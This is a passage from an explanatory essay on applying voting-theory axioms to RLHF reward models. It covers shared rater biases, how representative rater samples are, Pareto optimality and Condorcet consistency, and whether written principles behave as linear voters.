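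Averaging can't remove errors that all raters share. Dai and Fleisig suggest modelling these errors with a weight w for each feature, so that a person whose true weights are θ₁, θ₂ and so on answers as if they were w₁θ₁, w₂θ₂ and so on. Suppose everyone truly cares only about accuracy, with vector (1, 0), but length also sways them, so they answer as if their vector were (1, 0.5). (This example needs a bias added to the weights, since multiplying a weight of zero leaves it at zero.) All raters would then pick the longer of two equally accurate responses, and PO would require the reward to do the same, because the axiom applies to the raters' unanimous answers even when they are mistaken. Length isn't always a problem. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, choosing the response with more words matched the rater's choice only 50.8% of the time.

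### Raters are not an electorate

Dai and Fleisig compare the usual setting of voting theory with RLHF:

| | Voting | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | a fixed list | a sample of all possible prompts and responses |
| Participants | the people whose preferences count | evaluators who may not represent the public |
| Input | often a full ranking from everyone | comparisons of a few options, with no guarantee of who sees what |
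| Output | one or more winners | a score for any response, including new ones |
| Test of success | axioms, or the total reward lost | accuracy on new responses |

The difference in participants may be the hardest to fix with more data. In the Reddit summary data, Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers after removing those with few annotations, and these workers had labelled an average of about 4,000 pairs each. If half the public holds some preference, a random sample of 40 people estimates that share with a standard error of 8 percentage points, however many comparisons each person makes. With 1,500 people, the standard error is 1.3 points.

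Barreto and colleagues prove a general version of this. With a fixed number of raters, their bound on the error never reaches zero, even with unlimited answers from each. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest with one answer per rater. This design also needs the fewest answers to estimate the average voter, but one answer is too few to estimate a rater's personal vector.

Random sampling error is also the best case. If the workers are mostly young or mostly from one country, recruiting more in the same way won't remove the bias. Developers usually can't correct this bias by reweighting, because the answers are anonymous. Barreto and colleagues note that an anonymous ID number for each rater would be enough to fit personal vectors, but reweighting would also require facts about the raters, such as age and country.

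Dai and Fleisig also adapt the axioms to RLHF, but their version of *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to follow the average voter rather than the majority. Under their definition, a rule must rank a above b whenever the average voter's reward for a is higher by some margin. They describe this as capturing majority preference, but in an earlier example, the average voter supported a move that 90% of voters opposed.

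This version of unanimity is more useful because it applies only when every voter prefers a to b by more than a margin ε. In the six-candidate example, the majority preferred c′ to c by only 0.05, so a margin of 0.05 would allow that reversal, but not the much larger ones that the same fitted reward produces on candidates further away.

### Are written principles better voters than people?

Hollender and Kraiczy think that linearity and Pareto optimality are more suitable when the voters are a few written principles than when they are a crowd of raters. Their reason for Pareto optimality is that unanimity becomes rarer as the number of raters grows.

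How quickly unanimity becomes rarer as raters are added depends on how similar the raters are. If 90% of the population prefers one response, five random raters all prefer it 59% of the time, ten do 35% of the time, and 100 almost never do. In the Habermas Machine data, groups of five were unanimous on about a quarter of pairs. If every pair had the same split, it would be about 76% to 24%, and groups of ten would be unanimous on only 6% of pairs.

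Linear voters with bounded disagreement can all agree on many directions when there are few features. With two features and voters spread over an arc of 60 degrees, even a million voters all agree on two thirds of directions. But with 768 features and voters spread throughout a cone extending 30 degrees from its axis, they all agree only on directions within 60 degrees of the axis or its opposite. Almost no random direction is that close, because in high dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given axis.

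By the same arithmetic, k principles with perpendicular vectors all give the same ranking in a share 2^(1−k) of uniform comparisons, which is 25% for three principles but only 0.2% for ten. So the argument supports PO for a short list like "helpful, honest and harmless" but not for a constitution with dozens of independent clauses.

Real principles are often far from perpendicular, which makes agreement more common but can give overlapping principles more weight than the developer intended. In the embedding that Eldagla and colleagues used, the vectors for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, and by one measure eleven named concepts amounted to three or four independent ones. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to helpfulness, safety and values, but safety and values point in practically the same direction, perpendicular to helpfulness. The average voter then puts twice as much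 weight on safety as on helpfulness.

The case for linearity is weaker than the case for PO. A principle such as "be concise" plausibly corresponds to a direction, since one response can be more concise than another by any amount. But "never reveal a private address" gives no reason to prefer either response in most pairs, because most pairs contain no addresses. A linear voter is indifferent only when the difference between the two responses' vectors is exactly perpendicular to its own vector, and Hollender and Kraiczy assume that no voter is ever tied between two candidates. If a developer forces a language model to choose anyway, its choices on these pairs will depend on something other than the principle, and they can break unanimity even when all the other principles agree. Treating such a principle as abstaining on these pairs would avoid this.

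Hollender and Kraiczy don't test whether principles are linear. The experiments with concept vectors suggest that a principle's direction depends partly on the examples used to find it. One could test linearity directly by having a language model judge pairs under one principle, fitting a vector to its judgments on some topics, and measuring how well that vector predicts its judgments on others. Unlike a human rater, the model can judge thousands of pairs and repeat any of them, so the test could also measure how much of the error comes from inconsistency in the model's judgments.
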